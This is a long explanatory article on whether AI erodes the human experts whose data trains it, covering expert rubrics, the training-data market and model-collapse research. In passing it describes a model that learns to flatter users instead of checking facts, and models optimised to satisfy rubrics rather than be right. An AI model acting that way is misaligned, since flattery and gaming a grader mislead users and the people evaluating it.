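# Whether AI erodes the supply of human experts whose work trains it

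## The claim that AI depletes the experts it learns from

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their skill from human work. They learned law, medicine, programming and mathematics first from text that trained people wrote, and then from trained people whom AI companies paid to write good answers and mark bad ones. Most of those people became experts by taking a junior job, doing routine work under supervision for some years, and gradually learning to do harder things. AI now does a growing part of that routine work. Some engineers, economists and education researchers have concluded that AI may be using up the supply of experts that its own improvement depends on.

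*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) traces part of the worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation raises the need for human skill while reducing the chances to acquire it. Unlike earlier automation, language models also learn from the people whose training they interrupt. Harker (2026), who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, states the labour-market half of the worry in the title *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*.

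Ahmad Al-Dahle, chief technology officer of the home-rental company Airbnb, gave the clearest statement of the whole claim in an essay published on the technology site VentureBeat in May 2026. He previously led generative AI at Meta, including the team behind its Llama models, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026). His argument depends on the role people play in training a model.

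### How models learn from people

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not ensure that it follows instructions, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods. Experts contribute to pretraining without meaning to, through the textbooks, court judgments and code they wrote for other readers.

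The next step is fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which people write good answers to sample requests and the developer trains the model to imitate them. A lawyer might draft a reply to a tenant who wants a deposit back, and the model learns to produce similar replies.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that qualities like tone, safety or creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct response. Imitation works less well for these qualities, so developers collect human preferences. The model produces several responses to one request, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people would prefer.

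In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many answers, each attempt receives such a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from the reward model or from a program that runs a test or compares the answer with a known solution. A score from such a program is called a verifiable reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes imitating demonstrations as reproducing human-like form without aiming at correctness, and training on verifiable rewards as aiming at correctness while ignoring form. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) summarises the methods by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement against a program.

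Developers repeat these later stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes teams continually revising the preference data, test prompts and reward models. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this work after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international scientific report of that name. So the demand for expert data (demonstrations, corrections, grades, scoring criteria and test tasks that skilled people make to train or evaluate AI) has so far recurred.

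### Why Al-Dahle thinks models still need human judges

Al-Dahle starts from the premise that, to keep improving at knowledge work, AI systems need either a dependable way of improving themselves or human evaluators who can catch their errors. He thinks the industry has invested enormously in self-improvement and given almost no thought to the evaluators.

The obvious objection is that AI can learn without human experts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Al-Dahle credits the same process with Move 37, which astonished professionals in the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. That move was actually played by AlphaGo, an earlier program that had started from records of human games, but the error does not affect his argument. Go has complete and permanent rules, and every game ends in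 an indisputable win or loss. Knowledge work has neither feature. Legislatures pass new laws, banks invent new instruments, and a legal strategy that worked in 2022 may fail after a court changes its reading of the law. It may take years to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Al-Dahle concludes that people have to stay in the evaluation chain.

The argument holds that good evaluators need tacit as well as codified knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down and can be learned from texts. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down; the philosopher Michael Polanyi described it as knowing more than we can tell. In contract law, the rule that a common-law court may refuse to enforce a penalty clause is codified, and any textbook on contracts covers it. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings,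 gives an example of tacit knowledge in the lawyer who can spot the problem in a contract before reading it carefully. Lawyers develop this skill by working through cases unaided, making mistakes and being told about them.

Developers already try to rely less on experts by using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. Al-Dahle agrees that rubrics reduce the need for human evaluators. But a rubric includes only what its writer knew to look for, and a model optimised hard against one becomes very good at satisfying it, which may not be the same as being right. A rubric also can't capture an expert's sense that something is off. People acquire that sense early in their careers, in the jobs that he says companies automated first.

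### The loop, link by link

These points form a loop. People become experts through junior work, experts produce data, the data improve models, and better models replace junior work, so fewer people become experts. Al-Dahle does not divide the loop into these four steps, but the division is useful because the loop does harm only if a further condition holds at each step.

Junior work forms experts. For this to matter, practice on real work has to be something that courses and simulations cannot cheaply replace. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, express the idea as an equation for the stock of human expertise, S. In simplified notation:

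change in S = δ × E^γ × (W + σV)^(1−γ) − d × S

E is time in education, W is time on routine work, and V is time in simulated practice. σ measures how closely simulated practice matches real work, from 0 to 1. γ is higher in fields that rest mostly on theory and lower in fields that people learn by doing. δ scales the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which expertise is lost. Because the equation multiplies education by practice, no new expertise forms if W and V both fall to zero, however long people study, and the existing stock shrinks. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". This result follows from the equation's assumption that education without practice produces no expertise. Under the same equation, more and better simulated practice can prevent the loop.

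*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) gives a reason why firms may not go on teaching beginners after the routine work has gone. Nobody can verify whether an expert has passed on tacit knowledge, so the expert and the beginner cannot simply write a contract for it. Instead, the beginner works alongside the expert in return for being taught. Once AI does that work more cheaply, the beginner has little left to offer. The economist Rayo, who has modelled the same bargain with Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, told Kellogg Insight (2026) that AI "risks destroying that system".

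The loop continues only if AI developers keep wanting new data from experts. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, assume something close to the opposite. In their model of the economy, work produces data as a by-product, the data never lose their value, and labour "trains its own replacement". On that assumption, a profession could disappear and still leave enough data behind. Al-Dahle's remarks about new laws and shifting courts in effect deny that assumption, and Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy*, offers some experimental support for his side. Le trained successive generations of a small language model on 2,000 invented facts, which changed at a set rate. Part of each generation's training text came from the generation before. The faster the facts changed, the less accurate the models became and the more outdated answers they gave. The model was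 tiny by current standards, however, and the experiment tested facts rather than skills. Expert data must also age at very different rates across fields, since tax law changes every year and anatomy hardly changes at all.

Experts also have a reason to keep selling their corrections, even though each one becomes training data for automating similar tasks. An expert who refuses only loses the fee to a competitor, a dilemma that Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Expert data can therefore look plentiful for years while the number of beginners falls.

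The claim depends on experts' data making models better, and on models being unable to get the same guidance elsewhere. Where a verifiable reward exists, a program can do much of the judging, which weakens the loop. Lovett acknowledges that the framework assumes AI will keep needing human oversight in work with serious consequences, and that if AI became reliable without it, the problem would change from a shortage of expertise to the displacement of workers. The claim is most open to challenge on this point because each new generation of models changes the evidence.

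The claim depends on better models replacing junior work. They would have to substitute for beginners across most of a profession instead of helping them, with no new kind of beginner's job appearing in time. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young Americans has fallen relative to that of older colleagues, though the wider labour-market evidence is mixed. Headcounts also miss part of the problem, because a firm may keep its junior posts while AI does the tasks that juniors used to learn from. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in February 2026, argues that the tools that let novices perform more like experts also make them less likely to become experts.

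AI could deplete a profession's experts without anyone intending it. Lovett compares expertise to a common pasture. A firm that cuts a junior post keeps all the money it saves, but the whole profession later has one fewer experienced person to hire. Lovett presents this depletion as a prediction and adds that most professions show no measurable disruption in hiring so far. If a lack of expert data stalled the models, they would also stop taking over more junior work, though they would keep the work they already had.

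### Recursive training and the loss of experts

The loss of experts, a change in what people learn to do for a living, is a different danger from model collapse, though much writing on this subject confuses the two. Model collapse is a statistical fault in which models lose variety and accuracy, beginning with rare cases. It can be caused by recursive training, which means training a model on the output of earlier models, possibly over many generations.

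Model collapse and the loss of human experts can each happen without the other. A developer could spoil a model through careless use of synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produced, even in a country with plenty of working lawyers. Law firms could stop hiring beginners because of models trained only on human writing. The remedies differ too. Le observes that every effective remedy for collapse brings in information from outside the loop, such as fresh human data or a check against the truth, and that the theory of collapse assumes this supply exists. A developer can halt much of the decay by keeping old human text in the training data, but that text contains nothing about a statute that parliament passed last month.

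Recursive training could still contribute to the loss of experts in two ways. First, developers who can generate acceptable demonstrations with a model may commission fewer from experts. This effect alone seems weak, since few people study medicine in order to produce training data. The second and stronger effect is on ordinary employment. Synthetic data improve the models, which then do more of the work that firms used to give to beginners. If recursive training made the models worse instead, firms would have less reason to replace junior staff with them. The risks of worse models and fewer experts therefore partly offset each other, and it is a mistake to add them together.

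The loss of experts can also harm AI. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) describes buyers who can no longer tell, at a reasonable cost, whether work rests on years of learning or came cheaply from a model. They pay the same for both, so the people who invested the years leave the market. Developers then train the next models on text that contains more model output, which raises the risk of collapse. Cao also expects that having fewer juniors with deep experience would mean fewer evaluators, which would make checking more expensive even in fields like medicine, where it still works. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a similar social dilemma, in which each user gains by using AI but widespread use may degrade it for everyone.

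### Fields that nobody needs

Al-Dahle extends the argument beyond hiring, suggesting that a field can die because organisations stop needing its practitioners, even if nobody decides to stop training them. In his example, employers no longer need advanced mathematicians for daily work, so the financial reason to become one disappears and fewer people can reason at the frontier of the field. He attributes past losses of knowledge, such as Roman concrete, to plague, conquest or the collapse of institutions, but suggests that many individually sensible decisions would be enough to cause this one. The loss would also be hard to notice, because models that had learned from the field's last practitioners could keep scoring well on benchmarks for another decade.

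Mathematics fits the claim poorly because AI systems in 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, with programs to check the proofs. New results could continue even if the profession shrinks. Al-Dahle's example of structural engineering is stronger. Firms can already automate much of the work, but he says that the people who understand why certain approaches work are those who spent years getting it wrong first, and that without this practice a society can't even tell what knowledge it has lost. How much this matters depends on how far one is willing to trust a model that nobody can independently correct.

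Lovett does not want AI development to slow down, and he concedes that researchers may find ways to evaluate models without human judgement, perhaps through better synthetic data or models that reliably correct themselves. But he argues that no such method exists today, and that ignoring the problem does the same harm whether the need for people is permanent or temporary. That last claim does not follow, because the harm to developers depends on how long the need lasts. Lovett estimates that if firms began cutting junior posts in 2023, the gap among experienced workers would appear only between 2030 and 2045. If models can manage without human evaluators before then, their developers will have lost little by neglecting to train beginners, whatever the beginners have lost. But if models still need evaluators, the shortage will arrive when replacements are years from ready.

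## What human experts contribute to AI training

In 2026 developers use six main kinds of expert data, and some would be much harder to replace with a model's output than others.

### Six kinds of expert data

Written demonstrations correct errors of form and approach. A model trained on every textbook on contracts may still be unable to write a useful letter to a client. Demonstrations are slow to write. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a project involving several hundred people at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to make training data. Each task took hours and involved writing a request that a chatbot user might make, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal.

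Experts can compare two answers faster than they can write one, and their comparisons can teach a model to avoid faults that nobody has put into words, such as a tone too confident for the evidence. But a choice alone gives little information about why the expert made it. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, describes a model that learns to tell users they have made an excellent point instead of checking facts. Comparing answers also gets harder when they are all fairly good. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, physicians gave most conversations a 4 or 5. They agreed on the general standard but could not reliably rank the conversations.

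A rubric records an expert's reasons for judging an answer good or bad, so it catches answers that read well but leave out something important. Dzieza traces the demand for rubrics to a growing worry in the AI industry that progress would level off. Models had improved reliably at programming, where a computer can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria that serve as a substitute.

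Experts also write questions that current models get wrong. Developers use these to find where the errors are and decide what other data to order. For *ClinConsensus*, a set of Chinese medical test cases from Alibaba, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts grade answers from three leading models and threw out every case on which the combined score exceeded 50%. Once models can answer such questions, developers need harder ones.

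In a simulated work environment, a model learns a job by practising it. Programmers build a copy of an application, such as an accounting package. An expert sets a task and defines what the finished work should look like, and a program checks the work and rewards the model if the result is correct. An AI agent (a model that acts through software) may explain correctly how to reverse a duplicate payment and then reverse the wrong one, and practice corrects that error. Mercor's co-founder Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that in 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

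Developers can also record the screen, clicks and keystrokes in order while an expert does ordinary work, then train a model to predict each action from what was on the screen. Recordings include small steps that people take without noticing and would leave out of a written account, such as opening last year's file before trusting this year's figure. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to teach a model to play the video game Minecraft, starting from about 2,000 hours of recorded play by contractors. Recordings capture only part of an expert's tacit knowledge, because they show what the expert did but not why.

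### From a doctor's judgement to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known collection of expert rubrics. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion adds or subtracts points.

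*ClinConsensus* works in much the same way, and Zheng and colleagues explain how its physicians arrived at the criteria for one case. A 62-year-old man who has had high blood pressure for ten years develops chest tightness and palpitations on exertion, then chest pain with sweating at night that goes away by itself. A physician recognises a possible acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart, and would send him for emergency evaluation even though the pain stopped, which might reassure a layperson.

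The physicians turned this judgement into a criterion that the answer must use urgent language to tell the man to seek care. This is one of 30 criteria for the case. Others require the answer to list warning symptoms early and point out missing information, such as whether he is short of breath. A second physician then reviews the case.

To score a chatbot's answer, a grading model receives the case, the answer and this single criterion, and returns true or false with a short reason. Advice to see a doctor if the pain comes back would presumably fail, while advice to call an ambulance now would pass. The grader repeats this for the other 29 criteria, and an answer that satisfies 15 of the 30 scores 50%. On average, the eleven models that Zheng and colleagues tested satisfied 60% of the general criteria that recur across cases, such as clear communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of the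 criteria about the medicine of the particular case.

The Chinese benchmark counts every criterion equally, whereas HealthBench gives more points to the important ones. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, used HealthBench's scoring method for law and finance. At Scale AI, another data company, they recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 19,356 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. The score for one answer is:

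score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)

One of their tasks concerns a man in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer from his own driveway after the officer searched his house without a warrant. Prosecutors charged the man with felony wiretapping because the video had sound. The rubric gives 10 points for stating that people may record police in public and 10 for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision. It gives 8 for citing a state ruling on criminal intent, 7 for noting that a driveway is often open to public view, and 3 for suggesting that the man's lawyer talk to the prosecutor before filing a motion.

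If these five criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that missed *Glik* and the prosecutor would score 25 out of 38, or 0.66. But the full rubric also lists faults. If the same answer brought up speedy-trial rights or statutes of limitations, which the rubric treats as "critically detrimental", it would lose at least 8 more points and score 0.45 or lower. These are real defences that a textbook would cover, but knowing that they are a distraction in this case takes something closer to the tacit knowledge Al-Dahle has in mind.

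An expert such as a lawyer can write a rubric for grading a model's answers. When a developer uses that rubric in training, the score becomes the reward, and the same rubric can grade any number of attempts.

### The market for expert data

AI developers buy much of this work through intermediaries. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform for software engineers. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. That figure includes what Mercor pays its contractors. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it lost Meta because of a data breach in the spring, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but Mercor told Dzieza that about 30,000 professionals work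 on its platform each week.

Surge AI earned an estimated $1.2 billion in 2024 from about twelve AI labs and uses about 50,000 expert contractors, according to Sacra's market-research page *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*. Scale AI reportedly took in $870 million that year, and Futurum Group's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune* later put its revenue at $1.13 billion. Scale has about 300,000 contractors, according to Sacra, but it built its business on simpler labelling, so many of them may not be experts. Many labs stopped working with Scale after Meta invested in it and hired its chief executive, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*.

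Turing, another competitor, focuses on software engineers. Handshake, which started as a careers network for students, now contracts with lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade AI answers. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, attribute the rise in both companies' sales to the labs' demand for such data.

Advertised pay varies widely. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge.

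These sums show that labs want expert data, but not that they would stop making progress without it. Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* calls the data companies important but "not absolutely crucial", because customers have sometimes cut their spending. The money also comes from very few buyers, so the market could shrink quickly if two or three labs changed their methods.

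### The people who do the work

Many of the workers in Dzieza's feature came to training because work in their own fields had become scarce. One, whom he calls Katya, had moved from journalism to content marketing, and AI then automated much of that work. "My job is gone because of ChatGPT", she told him, and now a recruiter was inviting her to train a model to do that job. She signed a contract, agreed to install monitoring software, and liked the work, which was interesting and well paid. Two days later the project stopped, and the company soon cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with 45 minutes' notice.

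Others describe the same uncertainty. One worker waiting for news about a batch of tasks wants to know "whether I can sleep or not", in a passage of the feature quoted by the blog Almost Social. A screenwriter calls it "the gig economy to the very extreme" in an extract published by Longreads. Some contractors told Bloomberg that Mercor monitors them intrusively and that they felt "treated like cattle", according to Moneywise. Workers have also sued, arguing that data companies wrongly class them as independent contractors. A video editor jokes that she is training AI to take her job someday, in a Wall Street Journal quote repeated by Futurism.

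Dzieza interviewed dozens of people, but reporters investigating bad conditions are likely to hear from those who suffered them, so these accounts can't show how common the experience is. They do show that layoffs can increase the supply of expert data at first, because laid-off copywriters and lawyers already know their trade and have time for paid training work.

### Work that models are taking over

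Grading is the expert task that models have taken over most completely. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians grade the same answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two groups agreed at 0.77 on average. GPT-5.1, without special training, agreed with the physicians at 0.76. A much smaller model, which Zheng and colleagues trained on 52,209 physician decisions, reached 0.83. A model can agree with each group more than the groups agree with each other because it learns the physicians' common standard without any one doctor's mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues found a similar result in law and finance, where the best model agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed among themselves. Paying a second expert to apply a finished rubric therefore adds little, although agreement doesn't prove that either side is right.

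Rubrics can also be reused after experts have written them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. A model did the grading, so the team could use 41,180 items of physicians' judgement without having physicians write new criteria. In *FinProBench* (2026), a test built from finished documents by finance practitioners, about 65% of criteria could be reused across tasks in the same role, while the rest had to be written for each task.

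Experts are also moving from writing rubrics to correcting them. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on real online consultations in China, a model drafts the rubric from the original doctor's reply. Physicians point out missing criteria, wrong weights and unsafe advice, and the model revises the draft until they have no more corrections.

Demonstrations seem to be the next expert contribution that AI training will no longer need, at least for routine cases. When Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the study's cases, their answers met 34% of the grading criteria, while the models' answers to the full set met between 40% and 52%. The comparison is rough because other physicians graded the doctors' answers while a model graded the chatbots', and busy doctors may leave out what seems obvious to them. But the grading model was stricter than physicians when both marked the same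 answers, so the difference in graders probably doesn't explain the models' lead. A leading model would now learn little about completeness from copying a typical doctor's written answer, though the same doctor may still notice a dangerous omission in the model's answer.

Demand is growing for new criteria, hard questions and simulated workplaces. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five questions in the public AI benchmarks it indexes. Among healthcare practitioner occupations, the figure is 12 of 89. Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding them scarce, but experts would still have plenty of work even if the true coverage were twice as high.

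### How far seniority matters

How soon a drop in the number of beginners would affect AI training depends on how senior the experts have to be. The best evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues' two groups of graders. In one, 80 of the 90 physicians were residents, the most junior grade. The other had 45 physicians and no residents. The groups marked 51% and 54% of the criteria as satisfied, and their average agreement of 0.77 suggests that junior doctors can apply a rubric about as well as senior ones. Seniority may explain some of the remaining disagreement, because the study did not report how well physicians of the same rank agree.

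Many of the disputes were over answers that were medically sensible but vague. One chatbot gave a plausible overview to a diabetic patient with chest tightness and near-fainting, without stating exactly when to call for help. The physicians disagreed on whether such general advice met the specific criteria. A more precise rubric would settle many such cases, so grading again depends heavily on whoever writes the rubric.

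Hiring for the projects suggests that seniority matters more for writing and checking rubrics. For the largest part of *ClinConsensus*, 100 attending physicians wrote the cases, and 19 chief and associate chief physicians checked their work. Akyürek and colleagues required a law degree for legal tasks, and a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience for finance. For *ProfBench* (2025), a similar test, people with doctorates wrote the chemistry and physics criteria. But these choices show only what the builders thought necessary. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Akyürek and colleagues compared rubrics by junior and senior writers on the same cases, which would settle whether seniority matters.

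### How much of a profession AI training uses

The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers and roughly a million practising physicians. Mercor's 30,000 weekly workers and Surge's 50,000 contractors come from every field and many countries. Even if all of them were American lawyers, they would be about 6% of the profession.

Most experts who train AI work part-time or in bursts, so hours are a better measure of demand than headcount. If Mercor paid out its entire $2 billion at an average of $100 an hour, it would buy 20 million hours a year, equivalent to about 10,000 full-time workers. That is less than 1% of the number of American lawyers. At $50 an hour, the figure would be 20,000, which is still small.

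For one large project, Zheng and colleagues estimate that each case takes 8 to 16 hours of a physician's time to write and another 2 to 4 to review. All 2,500 cases, in 36 specialties, come to between 35,000 and 40,000 hours, or up to 20 physicians working for a year. The researchers put the cost at very roughly 1.6 million yuan, which is only about $6 an hour. The estimates of hours and cost may both be quite inaccurate, but a developer who finds American doctors too expensive can evidently hire doctors in other countries for much of this work.

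A smaller profession would not soon leave AI training short of experts. If the number of American lawyers fell by half, data companies would still need only a small fraction of those who remained. The companies could also increase their demand for experts several times over before they competed seriously with hospitals and law firms for staff.

Shortages are more likely in narrow specialties, which such totals hide. Writing the rubric for the driveway case required knowing how New Hampshire's courts read one statute, and few lawyers know that. On 160 of the cases in *ClinConsensus*, no model met even ten of the 30 criteria. In one of these, about a cancer patient with suspected lung inflammation from immunotherapy, every model left out the same specialist tests. As models master common problems, developers will need more of their expert data from fields like these, where a few dozen retirements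 without replacements could cause a shortage.

These totals also don't measure skill. If lawyers and doctors who had always worked with AI were worse at noticing what a model had left out, the rubrics they wrote to correct it would leave out the same things.

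## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models

A lawyer who has always worked with AI may overlook whatever the AI leaves out. The effect is more direct for a model trained on another model's text, because it can't learn what the text omits. Over several generations of models, these losses can add up to model collapse.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one medical report in a thousand describes a particular rare disease, and a model has learned that frequency exactly. A developer has the model write 1,000 new reports. The chance that none of them describes the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new reports cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any later model trained on the second one's output. The disease could also appear in three reports by chance, but a later round may undo that increase.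 A disease that has vanished does not return, so variety shrinks over many rounds.

Quantities behave in a similar way. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (a measure of its spread). Draw n samples from it and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then draw n samples from the fitted curve and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average too small, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. After k rounds:

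expected variance = original variance × ((n − 1)/n)^k

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 61% remains after 50 rounds. With n = 1,000, 95% would remain, and with n = 10, only about 0.5%.

Extreme values disappear faster than the overall spread shrinks. In the original distribution, about one sample in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance fell to 61% of its original value and the mean stayed the same, fewer than one in 8,000 would lie that far out. In practice the mean also drifts, because each fit estimates it with a small error. After 50 rounds it has typically moved by about 0.6 of the original standard deviation.

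Correcting the estimate for its bias doesn't prevent this. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that even with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance eventually shrinks to zero and the fitted curve moves arbitrarily far from the original. This happens because the errors multiply. If one round raises the variance by 10% and the next lowers it by 10%, 99% of the original variance remains. The paper also attributes error to networks too limited to represent the data and to imperfect training procedures.

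Recursive training can matter even for language models trained on trillions of words, because the relevant n for a rare subject is closer to the number of examples of that subject, which may be a hundred or fewer. The specialist knowledge that developers most need experts to provide is therefore also the most vulnerable to recursive training.

### The experiment behind the alarm

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with their July 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, they had the model write the next 64. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next generation of the model on it. They ran the whole sequence five times.

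In one experiment, each later generation of a language model trained on text generated by the one before, and the loss in performance was measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When the later generations trained on no original text, perplexity on real Wikipedia articles rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

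In one example, each model had to continue a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The original model produced muddled but relevant text about churches. The ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The experiment shows that the effect occurs in language models, but under harsh conditions. The researchers discarded all or most of the human text at each generation. They generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable wording and so removes unusual text before the next model trains. Even then, the later models had learned part of the task. The proof of total collapse applies to an unlimited number of generations, whereas the experiment covered only a few.

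Shumailov and colleagues worried mainly about the web, where future developers might be unable to separate human text from AI text. They suggested this gives a "first mover advantage" to companies that collected their data before chatbots became common.

### Keeping the original data

Developers have little reason to throw away their old text when they collect more. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if developers keep it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in the other they added the new stories to everything they already had.

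The models got worse in every configuration with replacement, but stayed as good or improved with accumulation. Under replacement, they got worse faster when the researchers set them to favour likely words, which suggests that beam search worsened the results of the Wikipedia experiment. Accumulation also protected a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It worked less well for a model that generates faces, which slowly got worse and stopped producing details such as glasses.

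The experiment supports keeping the original data, but it can't show that human authorship made the data valuable, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. In each round, the previous model generates T new examples, with random noise of variance σ². If the new examples replace the old, the error after n rounds is:

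error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the examples accumulate, the error never exceeds a fixed limit:

error ≤ σ²d/(T − d − 1) × π²/6

The first part of both formulas is the error of a model trained on the original data alone. The table shows how many times larger the error becomes. It includes a third case, in which the developer discards the original data but generates a bigger synthetic dataset each round.

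| Rounds | New data replace old | Growing dataset, all synthetic | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 1.63 |
| Unlimited | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

When the developer keeps every batch, the one added in round i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise adds 1/i² to the error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6. In the middle column, a larger dataset slows the decay but doesn't stop it.

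### When more data stops helping

A limit on the error is less reassuring for a developer who wants models to improve. Under accumulation, the regression model after 50 rounds is trained on 50 times as many examples as the first model and is still slightly worse. Developers normally rely on scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with more data and larger models. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how synthetic data can weaken these laws and even make a model lose skills.

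*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a mixture of human and synthetic data. For linear regression with plenty of examples, the error is approximately:

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic answers depart from the true ones. Adding data shrinks only the first term, so the error levels off at p²c² unless p falls towards zero. Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers this floor but does not remove it, and with enough human data the best weight for them is close to zero.

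According to the paper's abstract, a synthetic share of just 1% can cause collapse, but the formula implies that such a collapse may be mild. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 1% share produces an error floor of 0.0001. A model trained only on human data would need 10,000 examples for every input to reach an error that low. At a 50% share the floor is 0.25, which is serious.

In experiments with small GPT-2 models on children's stories, even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed improvement. When trained on synthetic text alone, deeper models lost their advantage over smaller ones once the dataset became very large. But *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so a careless textbook by a human author would also count. A consistent error in the data causes the floor on model error, whether a person or a model produced the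 data.

Dohmatob and colleagues disagree with Gerstgrasser and colleagues largely about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser's group uses the word for an error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob's group also uses it for an error that stops falling. A developer who keeps all the old human text could prevent the error from growing without limit and still find that it stops falling.

Later experiments suggest that the safe amount of synthetic data depends on how closely it resembles real data. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this for AI agents. At about 3.4 synthetic examples, generated by the AutoPlay method, per real one, success fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone. Methods whose examples drifted faster from real data reached that point sooner. Generating the data with several models instead of one appears to help little. Wang (2026),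 in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, found a slight benefit when all the data were synthetic and none when half were.

### Why a checker changes the result

Training on a model's output works better when something outside the model checks that output first. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on 30% of its attempts. A model trained on all those attempts would also be right about 30% of the time. But if a program reliably tests each attempt and the developer keeps only those that pass, the next model trains on correct answers. The first model produced those answers, but the test supplied the information about which ones were correct.

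A checker doesn't have to be perfect. Let q be the share of answers that are correct before checking, s the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. After checking:

correct share = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

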